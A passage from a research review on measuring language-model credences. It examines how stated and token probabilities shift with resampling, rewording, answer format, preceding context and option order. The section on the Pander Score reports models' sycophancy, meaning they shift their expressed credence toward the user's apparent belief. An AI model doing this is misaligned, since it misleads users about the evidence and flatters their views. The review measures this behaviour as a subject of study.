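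The objection applies most directly to token probabilities. If a rewording makes a model more likely to begin with "Sure" than with "Yes", the probability of "Yes" drops even though the model agrees just as strongly. Adding up the probabilities of all answers that mean yes, as Hofweber and colleagues propose, reduces the problem. Counting sampled answers has a similar weakness, since the program that counts them may treat "Fincher" and "David Fincher" as different directors. With stated probabilities, the only risk is that the program misreads the number, for instance by rejecting "80" because it expects 0.80. If it correctly extracts 0.92 from one wording and 0.64 from another, the probability the model states really does differ between the two wordings.

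Strict answer matching cannot explain the instability of probes, because probes involve no answer to score. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), the model being measured accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the reported number, and the text around the test items caused far more disagreement between models than the choice of items did.

A model used as judge also needs its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) replies to Hua and colleagues that if a judge absorbs the benchmark's sensitivity, someone still has to measure the judge's own. Hua and colleagues got almost identical results when they replaced their Gemini judge with GPT-4o-mini, but that doesn't test the wording of the judge's instructions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent sets of instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on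 7 of 10. Ten questions are very few, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a key, so the result is a reason to test a judge's instructions but not to avoid judges.

### One credence, or one for each context

Researchers disagree about how to interpret shifts in the reading that remain when the claim, the evidence and the scoring stay the same. On the single-credence view, a model has one credence in a proposition given its evidence, so any remaining variation across prompts is error. On the context-relative view, a model has beliefs only within a context, such as writing a news article or answering a pupil, so some of the variation is a real difference in belief.

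The best evidence on how much context matters comes from a study of preferences. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between two countries at a time on six questions, including which has better "vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. For one model, Llama-3.3-70B, they also tested whether the choices differed between paraphrases and between temperatures.

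| What changed (Llama-3.3-70B) | Comparisons with a significant difference | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

At the test's significance level, about 5 percent of comparisons would come out significant by chance. The temperature result matches that rate, and the paraphrase result is only slightly above it, with 3 significant comparisons found and 1.5 expected. Changes of context clearly produced more significant differences, but the table counts detectable differences without giving their size. The test also excluded the roughly 20 percent of choices that changed when the two options swapped places, and these may have included many of the choices most sensitive to wording.

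The questions about democracy and life expectancy are the closest to questions of belief. Across all five models, context made a significant difference in 31 percent of comparisons on these two questions, against 40 percent on the four matters of taste. The average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries (the "Global North" and "Global South") changed by 0.4 places on the factual questions and 1.9 places on the others. Credences in factual claims may therefore also vary with context, though perhaps less than these preferences do.

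When asked with no context, all five models favoured the Global North more than they did on average across contexts, so omitting context did not give a neutral result either. If beliefs behave similarly, a bare question gives the reading for one particular context, which may be unusual.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, one for each context. The pattern of the shifts supports this, since all five models moved towards the Global South when writing a video script. A defender of the single-credence view can reply that a video script is written for an audience, so the model may have the same opinion throughout and adjust what it writes to what the user seems to want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to separate these explanations.

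Evidence about how the model uses the claim would separate these views. Suppose a model states a higher probability for a claim in a news article than in a video script. In each context, the researcher could add a task that depends on the claim but that no reader will see, such as choosing a figure for a background calculation. If the choice shifts with the stated probability, that would support the context-relative view. If it stays the same, the context probably changed only how the model presented the claim.

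The two views give different estimates of error from the same readings. Suppose two wordings give readings of 0.80 and 0.76 in a news article, and 0.64 and 0.60 in a video script. On the single-credence view, the estimated true score is 0.70 and the errors are as large as 0.10. On the context-relative view, the estimated true scores are 0.78 for the article and 0.62 for the script, and no error is larger than 0.02. Researchers don't have to settle the dispute if they report the variation from context and the variation from wording separately, and limit their claims to the contexts they studied. Someone who wants to say what a model believes in general has to include context among the facets, even if that makes the reliability look poor.

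### Inferring credence from varied requests

The Pander Score of Botas and colleagues shows how to vary many features of a prompt at once. It measures sycophancy, which here means a model's tendency to express more support for a claim when the user seems to believe it. The tested models never have to state a probability. For each of 349 propositions, two other models write 32 realistic requests whose answers should depend on how likely the proposition is. For the claim that tariffs raise inflation, for example, a user might be preparing one budget for high inflation and one for low, and ask which deserves more detail.

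The requests vary in the user's apparent opinion (sceptical, neutral or believing), in length, in tone, in the user's role and in the kind of situation. Some ask for advice, and others for a finished product such as a memo. Two judge models then read each reply and estimate the credence it expresses, which they think of as the price a sincere, risk-neutral speaker would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if the claim is true. If their estimates differ by more than 0.2, the reply is left out. Otherwise the average is c, the expressed credence. The judges estimate v, the user's apparent credence, from the request in the same way. For each proposition, Botas and colleagues fit

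logit(c) = α + β × logit(v) + ε,

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The Pander Score is the average β times 100. In conversation it was 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 1 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With a score of 28, a model that expresses a credence of 0.50 to a neutral user would express about 0.40 to a user at 0.20 and about 0.60 to a user at 0.80. When the user assigned a task instead, the scores rose to 70 and 19, although Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where the truth of the claim seemed to matter.

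α may be more useful than the score itself for measuring belief. When the user is neutral, v is 0.50 and its logit is zero, so α gives the credence that the model expresses to a user with no apparent opinion. ε includes the effects of tone, length and role, which averaging over many requests reduces. The result is still an expressed credence. The judges are instructed not to speculate about any "true internal state", and a model that writes a memo based on a user's assumptions may not share them.

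Botas and colleagues checked the judges for coherence by having them score the same reply for a claim and for its negation. Over 40 pairs, the sum of the two credences differed from 1 by 0.029 on average. This shows that the judges are consistent, but not that the model would give consistent replies if users asked about the negation.

They also found that, in conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on requests written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. The author of the prompts is therefore a facet too, and a researcher who gets every paraphrase from one model cannot detect the effect of the author.

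## How stated probabilities move with resampling, rewording and answer format

A researcher can get a stated probability just by asking a model for one, but the answer can change if the researcher resends the prompt, rewords it, or asks for a verbal label instead of a number. Some published figures suggest that stated probabilities hardly move, and others that two ways of asking barely agree. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different statistics and because in some of them the models were almost equally confident about everything.

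### Repeating the same prompt

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 40% chance of answering a given prompt with "0.9", a 35% chance of answering "0.6" and a 25% chance of answering "0.5". Its answers average 0.695, with a standard deviation of 0.17. At temperature 0 it always answers "0.9", so the spread disappears, but the answer is well above the temperature 1 average.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the effect of a rewording. If a new wording changes the three probabilities to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, the average falls only from 0.695 to 0.68, but the answer at temperature 0 drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Researchers measuring the effect of wording should therefore compare averages over several sampled answers, at least for some of the propositions.

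Temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. This changes which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied for most probable. But a model that reasons at length before it answers chooses thousands of tokens, and one different choice early on can lead to a different argument and a different stated probability. How often this happens depends on the model and the provider's hardware, so it is worth repeating some prompts even at temperature 0.

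Dated version names reduce the risk that a provider replaces the model in the middle of a study. In *Look It Up*, a study of models that can search the web, Kale (2026) requested GPT-5 as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", which identifies a single release, but the name used for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no date. Without a dated name, a researcher can check for changes by running a fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.10, the average change over 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.10 × √2/√50 = 0.02, so a general shift of 0.05 would be noticeable. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average, so the researcher can also check whether individual readings changed more over the study than between two runs on the same day.

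In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which compares models' stated beliefs with their decisions, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much stated probabilities vary when the same prompt is repeated. They gave GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition, as a number between 0 and 1. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant colic, with 200 cases for each and five repetitions per case. The standard deviation across repetitions of the same prompt was 0.0965, averaged over models and conditions.

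A second version of the prompt told the model that its score would be the squared difference between its estimate and the outcome. This should make no difference to a model that already reports its credence. If its credence is p and it reports r, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²,

which is smallest when r = p. Penalties of other kinds can justify a different answer. Yamin and colleagues also wrote a version that penalizes the absolute difference, and under that rule a model with a credence of 0.70 does best to report 1, which brings its expected penalty down from 0.42 to 0.30. The squared-error version is therefore a fair test of stability and the absolute-error version is not.

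The root-mean-square difference between the original prompt and the squared-error prompt averaged 0.1228. The last column below gives the difference that resampling alone would produce if both prompts were equally noisy. It is √2 times the standard deviation, because both readings in a pair contain noise.

| Model | Standard deviation, same prompt | Difference between the prompts | Difference expected from resampling alone |
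|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.1100 | 0.1084 | 0.1556 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.0889 | 0.0700 | 0.1257 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0905 | 0.0945 | 0.1280 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0965 | 0.2182 | 0.1365 |

Only Llama clearly responded to the change of prompt. With noise subtracted, the root-mean-square shift in its readings was about 0.17. If every reading had moved by the same amount in the same direction, the correlation between readings under the two prompts would be unaffected, but decisions based on a fixed threshold could still change.

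The results for the other models are odd because their readings differed less between prompts than two runs of a single prompt should. Even if the second prompt produced no noise, the expected difference could not be smaller than the standard deviation under the first. Yet for GPT-5 with high reasoning, the difference was smaller in all four conditions. The main text gives no formula for the standard deviation, which may include variation from another source, or the paired runs may not have been independent. The 0.0965 is therefore best treated as a rough figure. It also doesn't show the large differences between tasks. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a standard deviation of 0.17 on the colic cases and 0.05 on the diabetes cases.

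An error of this size matters more when the true scores differ less. If the true scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, their standard deviation would be 0.29 and the test-retest reliability would be 0.0833/(0.0833 + 0.0093) = 0.90. If their standard deviation were only 0.10, the same error would reduce the reliability to 0.52.

### Rewording the instructions

The highest figures for stability under rewording come from Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, on four sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence in the answer. The researchers kept the question fixed, wrote the instructions in ten ways and always took the most probable token. For each question they calculated the standard deviation of the confidence across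 wordings, and defined

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation.

Stated confidence scored 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of about 0.01 and 0.02, far below the 0.0965 that Yamin and colleagues found without changing the prompt.

This is partly because Xia and colleagues deliberately removed sampling noise to isolate the effect of the prompt. Their rewordings were also mild. Their examples, "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", vary the instruction to answer but not the request for a confidence. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write stronger variations that keep exactly the same meaning.

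The measure also leaves out some of the changes that matter most for belief, because Xia and colleagues compare only wordings whose answers mean the same as the answer to the default prompt. Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with a confidence of 0.90 under nine wordings, including the default, and Sydney with a confidence of 0.90 under the tenth. The calculation excludes the tenth reading, so the robustness is perfect. But a confidence of 0.90 in Sydney leaves at most 0.10 for Canberra, so the model's credence in Canberra seems to have fallen by at least 0.80.

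A score near 1 is also easy to get if the readings hardly vary. Xia and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, meaning how far the confidence changes when the answer changes. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the confidence in the most common answer with the confidence in the least common one. They subtracted the typical difference in confidence between answers that meant the same. The results below are averages over the models.

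| Reading | Robustness, SciQ | Robustness, PopQA | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA, a probe applied to the end of the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| P(IK), a probe applied to the question only | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

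With a sensitivity of 0.03, a model might state 0.95 for Canberra and 0.92 for Sydney, although the two credences should not add up to more than 1. On PopQA, stated confidence differed from accuracy by 0.61 on average, which suggests the models were highly confident in most of their answers, right or wrong. P(IK) is almost perfectly robust, but it cannot respond to the answer at all because it uses only activations from the question. In this table, the measures that moved more with the wording also tended to respond more to the answer, so it would be a mistake to choose a measure by its robustness alone.

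Kale offers some evidence on newer models. Four models answered 783 factual questions and gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Kale also varied the prompt on 100 randomly chosen questions for the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports "high consistency" in their stated confidence. The result is plausible, but other figures in the study contradict each other. When GPT-5 could search the web, it did so on 655 of the 783 questions. It had answered 237 of those 655 correctly without search. Even if it also got the other 128 right, its accuracy without search would be at most 47 percent, not the 75.5 percent that Kale reports. The consistency finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

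The same study highlights the need to hold access to web search constant when measuring a model's beliefs. A search can supply evidence, so a change in confidence may be justified even when the question is the same. Kale concludes that access to search makes models overconfident. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 86.8 percent of the questions correctly with search and had an average squared error of 0.41. Claiming complete certainty in those same answers would have produced an error of only 0.13. Overconfidence alone therefore cannot explain an error of 0.41, and the direction of the effect remains unclear.

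### Stable averages and unstable readings

Researchers sometimes test robustness by comparing overall scores between prompts. In *I-CALM*, a study of when models should decline to answer, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence stays stable under paraphrases and changes of confidence scale. They ran GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 on the 14,267 questions of PopQA. For each prompt version, they calculated the share of wrong answers, the correlation of stated confidence with token probability, the average squared error and the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy). These measures all summarize the whole question set, so two prompts can get the same scores even when the model's stated confidence on individual questions differs.

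A small invented example shows how large the difference can be:

| Proposition | True or false | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Danube flows through Belgrade | True | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Bolivia has more inhabitants than Paraguay | True | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Lake Baikal lies in Mongolia | False | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The average reading is 0.50 under each wording, the same as the share of true propositions, so the model shows no overall overconfidence. The average squared error is 0.085 under both, and a threshold of 0.50 classifies every proposition correctly. Yet every reading differs by 0.30 between the wordings, and the two sets of readings correlate at only 0.47.

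A stable average can show whether a model is overconfident in general, but testing whether it believes a particular proposition, such as that the Danube flows through Belgrade, requires the readings for that proposition to agree.

### Changing the answer format

The lowest figures come from a comparison of answer formats in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), which tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 3,000 questions, half factual and half mathematical, and expressed its confidence in three formats. The first was a whole number from 0 to 100. The second was one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The third was a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

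Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between every pair of formats, and no pair came close to it. A rank correlation compares only the order of the readings, so the numerical values the researchers assign to the labels don't affect it.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
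| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

These figures probably overstate how unstable the models' confidence is. Of the 15,000 numeric answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little difference between questions for another format to reproduce. Suppose, as an extreme case, that differences between answers of 90 and above mean nothing. The numeric format then has only two useful values, high and not high. If a share q of the readings falls into one of two categories, the highest possible rank correlation with a reading that has no ties is

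√(3q(1 − q)).

With 12.5 percent of the answers below 90, this is √(3 × 0.125 × 0.875) = 0.57, so even a model that ordered the questions identically in both formats would miss the target of 0.60. The figure is rough because the labels also produce ties. But the observed correlation of 0.126 is so far below 0.57 that the crowding of numbers near 100 is unlikely to fully explain it.

Unlike the other formats, answer-or-pass requires a decision. Giving an answer held with credence p has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p) points, so a model should answer when p is above 2/3 and pass otherwise. Credences of 0.70 and 0.99 therefore lead to the same choice. If a model passed on a quarter of the questions, the formula above would give a maximum correlation of 0.75 with an untied reading. A model could reach the target, but only by following the rule almost perfectly.

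How the model understands the stakes also affects whether it answers or abstains, and instructions can easily change that choice. In the main experiments of Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini answered 97 percent of the PopQA questions when the prompt simply asked them, but only 29 percent when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. It answered 56 percent under a prompt that asked for a confidence, listed principles such as truthfulness and announced a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. With those payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the credence is above 0.70. None of these prompts provides evidence about the questions, so the simplest explanation is that they changed how sure the model had to be before it answered.

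Ghosh and colleagues found one inconsistency that is harder to explain away: when models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 26.8 percent of the time. At a credence of 0.90, answering earns 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 points on average and passing earns nothing. Either the stated numbers were too high or the models failed to apply the scoring rule, and both are plausible for models this small.

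The choice of models also limits how far the result extends. One of the five was a base model, with no training to follow instructions, and it used essentially only two of the five labels. Larger models may do better than these five. Xia and colleagues found that robustness improved mildly with size, though not for every model family and kind of reading. But Hung's experiments on preferences, described in the previous section, also found large differences between formats, so the problem may persist in stronger models.

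### Agreement with other kinds of reading

Instability between formats also limits how well stated confidence can agree with any other measure. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers and with a probe on the model's activations. Over all models and tasks, its rank correlation with these measures was only 0.086. The probe and the sampled answers agreed moderately in most cases, but they are not independent, because the researchers trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree.

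The attenuation formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from noise. If we treat the correlation of 0.126 between numbers and labels as the reliability of stated confidence, its correlation with any other reading should not exceed √0.126 ≈ 0.35. The observed correlation of 0.086 is well below this limit. Dividing it by 0.35 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.24, assuming the other readings contain no error. The formula applies strictly to ordinary correlations between parallel measures, so the exact value means little. But format noise alone does not seem to explain the disagreement, unless the other readings are also very unreliable.

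The problem would not have shown up in calibration error. On 842 questions with all three readings, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error. The stated confidences came from the label format, and Ghosh and colleagues had already adjusted them to match accuracy on other questions.

| Reading | Calibration error | Resolution | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
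| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between questions with high and low readings. Because only 28 percent of the answers were right, a program that returned 0.28 for every question would have no calibration error, no resolution, and an average squared error of 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20. Stated confidence lowered that squared error by only about 0.03. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the adjusted confidence never rose above 0.50, so it stayed near the overall accuracy and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among sampled answers had the largest calibration error but twice the resolution and the smallest squared error.

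### Why the high and low figures are compatible

A standard deviation gives the distance that readings move. A correlation between wordings or formats depends on that distance relative to the differences between propositions. Imagine a model that is nearly certain of everything, with true scores whose standard deviation is 0.01 and wording errors whose standard deviation is 0.03. The robustness measure of Xia and colleagues would be about 0.97. The correlation between two wordings would be only

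0.01² / (0.01² + 0.03²) = 0.10.

Both figures describe the same readings, but the first looks excellent, while the second is about as low as the correlation between numbers and labels in the Qwen models.

A model with the error of 0.0965 that Yamin and colleagues report would score about 0.90 on the robustness measure, lower than the nearly certain model. But if its cases were spread evenly from 0 to 1, its reliability would also be 0.90, far higher than the nearly certain model's. A study of wording effects should therefore report the standard deviation for each proposition, the spread between propositions and the correlation between wordings, because any one of them can mislead on its own.

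The studies also differ in what the stated probability refers to. Yamin and colleagues ask about a fixed event, such as whether a patient has heart disease, so a change in the number is a change in the probability stated for that event. The other studies ask how confident the model is in an answer it has just given. That number can be read as a credence in a particular proposition only if the researcher also records the answer. If a new wording produces a different answer with the same confidence, the number looks stable although the model now endorses a different claim. Stating the proposition in the prompt and asking for its probability is a safer way to measure belief.

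This leaves only limited evidence about any particular model. The best figures on repetition cover GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on medical cases. Detailed figures on mild rewording cover GPT-4o and several older model families, and Kale also briefly checked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison of numbers, labels and decisions covers only Qwen2.5 models with at most 7 billion parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and none of these figures applies to them. Anyone who wants to use stated probabilities from a newer model will have to measure their stability first.

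## How token probabilities and multiple-choice answers move with context and answer order

Researchers can avoid sampling noise by reading a probability from a model's output distribution. But that probability still depends on all the text before the answer, including instructions about how to reply and, in a multiple-choice question, the order of the options.

### From the probability of a string to the probability of a claim

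If an answer a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ and follows a text c, a language model gives it the probability

P(a | c) = P(a₁ | c) × P(a₂ | c, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | c, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Every factor depends on c, so the probability a model gives "Canberra" depends on the text before it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives a probability of 0.15 to starting its reply with "Canberra" and 0.80 to starting with "The capital of Australia is". If the user adds "Reply with the name only", the probability of "Canberra" might rise to 0.95. The added instruction moves probability from one wording of the same answer to another, without providing any evidence about Australia.

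For yes-or-no questions, Hofweber and colleagues' rule adds up the probabilities of equivalent answers. The list of equivalent answers to an open question has no clear end, so researchers usually score only one string.

Longer strings also get lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A common correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but the results are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. Suppose a model is certain to begin its answer with "New" and then gives "York" and "Delhi" 0.50 each. Both answers have a geometric mean of √(1 × 0.50) = 0.71, and the two add up to 1.41.

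### The same answers after different texts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much these scores change when only the preceding text differs. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, on four sets of questions covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and exam subjects. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, which they call settings, with 734 to 1,155 questions each.

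Kim and Kang prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They kept the guess, the stated probability and the label marking the guess right or wrong. They then placed the same guess after three different texts and, for each text, computed the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities, called the token score below.

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | Calibration error | AUROC |
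|---|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| The original request for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score unrelated to correctness has an AUROC of 0.50, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. So the token score after the bare question was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

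The mean score was nearly five times as high after the original request as after the bare question, but average calibration error was almost the same. After the bare question, the mean score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings, and after the original request it was above accuracy in all 20.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising every score by the same amount would not have changed it. Adding the original request raised AUROC in all 20 settings, so the context changed how the answers ranked by certainty. A researcher therefore can't convert token scores read after a bare question into scores read with the original request just by stretching or shifting the scale.

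The context also affected whether stated or token probabilities performed better. The stated probabilities, which stayed fixed, had an average AUROC of 0.702, which beat the token probabilities read after the bare question but not those read after the original request. The better measure by AUROC changed between these two contexts in 8 settings, counting only those where the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in both contexts. It also changed in 8 settings when Kim and Kang compared calibration error. Two studies of the same answers could therefore disagree about which measure is better just because they read the token probabilities after different texts.

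Some of the rise in the token score is a selection effect. The model generated each guess by picking the most probable token at each step after the original request, so the guess was bound to score well there. Kim and Kang checked this with a second set of answers, which the models gave when asked only for a short guess. The mean score of these answers rose from 0.157 after the bare question to 0.545 after the original request, while that of the original guesses rose more, from 0.149 to 0.732. Selection may explain more of the rise than this difference, because the two sets contained the same answer to about 40 percent of the questions.

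### Which part of the prompt matters

The bare question and the original request differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang also changed the prompt piece by piece. They paired each of four versions of the user's message with each of two opening words for the reply, and scored the original guesses in all eight combinations.

| User's message | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean score, "Answer:" | Mean score, "Guess:" |
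|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original request without its mention of probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full original request | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the change came with the instruction to give only a short guess. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, this instruction raised AUROC by 0.173 and tripled the mean score. Also asking for a probability did little to improve the ranking, and with "Answer:" it made the ranking slightly worse. Two prompts can give very different token scores even when neither asks for confidence, so it is not enough for a study to report that its prompt didn't ask for it.

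A likely explanation is that the instruction rules out full sentences and other phrasings of the same answer, which leaves more probability for the short string being scored, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The effect of each edit also depends on the others. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" added 0.062 to AUROC when the message contained only the question, but made almost no difference once the message asked for a short guess.

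The same pattern appeared in larger models (three Qwen2.5 models with 14 to 72 billion parameters and Ministral-3-14B), where the context changed the comparison with stated probabilities at least as much as in the smaller models. The effect was weaker in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The base-model result is less certain because three of the five models followed the requested format on only 12 to 37 percent of the questions.

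The probability a model states for an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. The trivia dataset lists several accepted names for many answers, and Kim and Kang gave the models one of these names and asked for the probability that it was correct. The models stated a probability 0.114 higher for the dataset's main name than for the first alternative, although both were right. Across all four datasets, the average difference in stated probability between a right answer and a plausible wrong one was only 0.056.

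Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and recommend measuring the token score in the prompt where it will be used. A researcher who wants a credence can also put the proposition in the prompt and ask for a one-token verdict, so that the probability is split among fewer strings. When Kim and Kang turned two of their datasets into multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, changing the prompt altered the comparison of calibration errors by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. Apart from the probability, both prompts in this test already asked for only a letter, which probably explains much of the improvement.

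### Preferences for positions and labels

In multiple-choice questions, a model may also favour an option because it comes first or because its label is "A". Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found that reordering the options could change a model's accuracy considerably, and suggested that this happens when the model is unsure between its leading choices. Later papers cite the size of these gaps differently, with *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, giving 13 to 75 percent and *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) giving 13 to 85 percent. Zheng and colleagues (2024) attributed these biases mainly to a preference for certain label tokens, and found that position effects depended on the model and task.

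In the usual layout, the first option is always labeled A, so reordering the options can't separate a preference for the first position from a preference for the label A. To test for a position effect, a researcher can keep each option's label and change only the order, listing "B. False" before "A. True", and see whether the result changes.

The largest recent study is *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, by Ok, Park and Lee (2026), which covers 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the answers to each question so that every option appeared once in every position, and counted how often the chosen option changed. In one example, Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off and chose A in all four orders, which was correct only when A was "heat". In the three orders where it chose "electrical", "solar" or "light", it still gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32.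 The chosen letters alone would not show that "heat" was a strong candidate in every position.

More accurate models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the share of answers changed across combinations of model and benchmark. Within a benchmark, changes were most common where the two leading options had similar probabilities. This fits the early suggestion about uncertainty, although Ok and colleagues did not test whether uncertainty causes the changes. In a belief study, answer order is therefore most likely to reverse the verdict on propositions with readings near 0.50.

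Average results can again hide these shifts. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* tested how often the model chose an "unknown" option instead of answering questions about social bias. Using one fixed order of the options instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But for 7.8 percent of the questions, whether the model answered depended on the order of the options.

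### A comparison with people

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then repeated them with rephrased statements, with the answer options reversed, and with a question mark instead of a colon at the end of the prompt. They measured the share of answers that stayed the same. To judge whether the models' inconsistency was unusual, they also gave the original and rephrased statements to 144 people in the United States.

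Most models were about as consistent as people under rephrasing, but the standard was lenient, since a model failed only if its consistency would have made it an outlier among the human participants. Jung and colleagues had no human results of their own for the reversed options, so they relied on earlier research, which had found that order has little effect on people, and expected a consistency close to 1.

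The figures below are averages over the three questionnaires, calculated from their results for four of the models.

| Model | Same answer after rephrasing | Same answer after reversing the options | Same answer after changing the punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

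Reversing the answer options clearly changed Llama's and Qwen's answers. The numerical labels moved with the options, so "5" meant "strongly agree" in both versions, and the effect must come from position rather than label. But reversing the options changed Gemini's answers no more than changing a punctuation mark did. Jung and colleagues ran the models at their default temperatures, so some answers would have changed even with an identical prompt. For Gemini, resampling may account for most of the inconsistency in all three columns, and comparing its order effect with an expected value of 1 would exaggerate the effect.

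### Balancing two orders

The usual remedy for an order effect is to ask each question in every order and average the readings. *GYROval* describes this as the only workable remedy when a provider returns text without probabilities. The researcher can then average the model's choices instead. Suppose a researcher asks whether Mount Kenya is higher than Mont Blanc and reads P(true), the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". P(true) is 0.80 when "True" is listed first and 0.55 when it is listed second.

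The simple average is (0.80 + 0.55)/2 = 0.675. The alternative is to average the log-odds (logits) and convert the result back into a probability:

logit(0.80) = 1.386

logit(0.55) = 0.201

average = 0.793, which corresponds to a probability of 0.689.

Averaging the two log-odds exactly cancels the model's preference for the first option if that preference adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The two readings are then L + b and L − b, where L is the log-odds without the preference. Their average is L, and half their difference is b = 0.593. Under this assumption, listing an option first multiplies its odds by e^0.593 ≈ 1.8.

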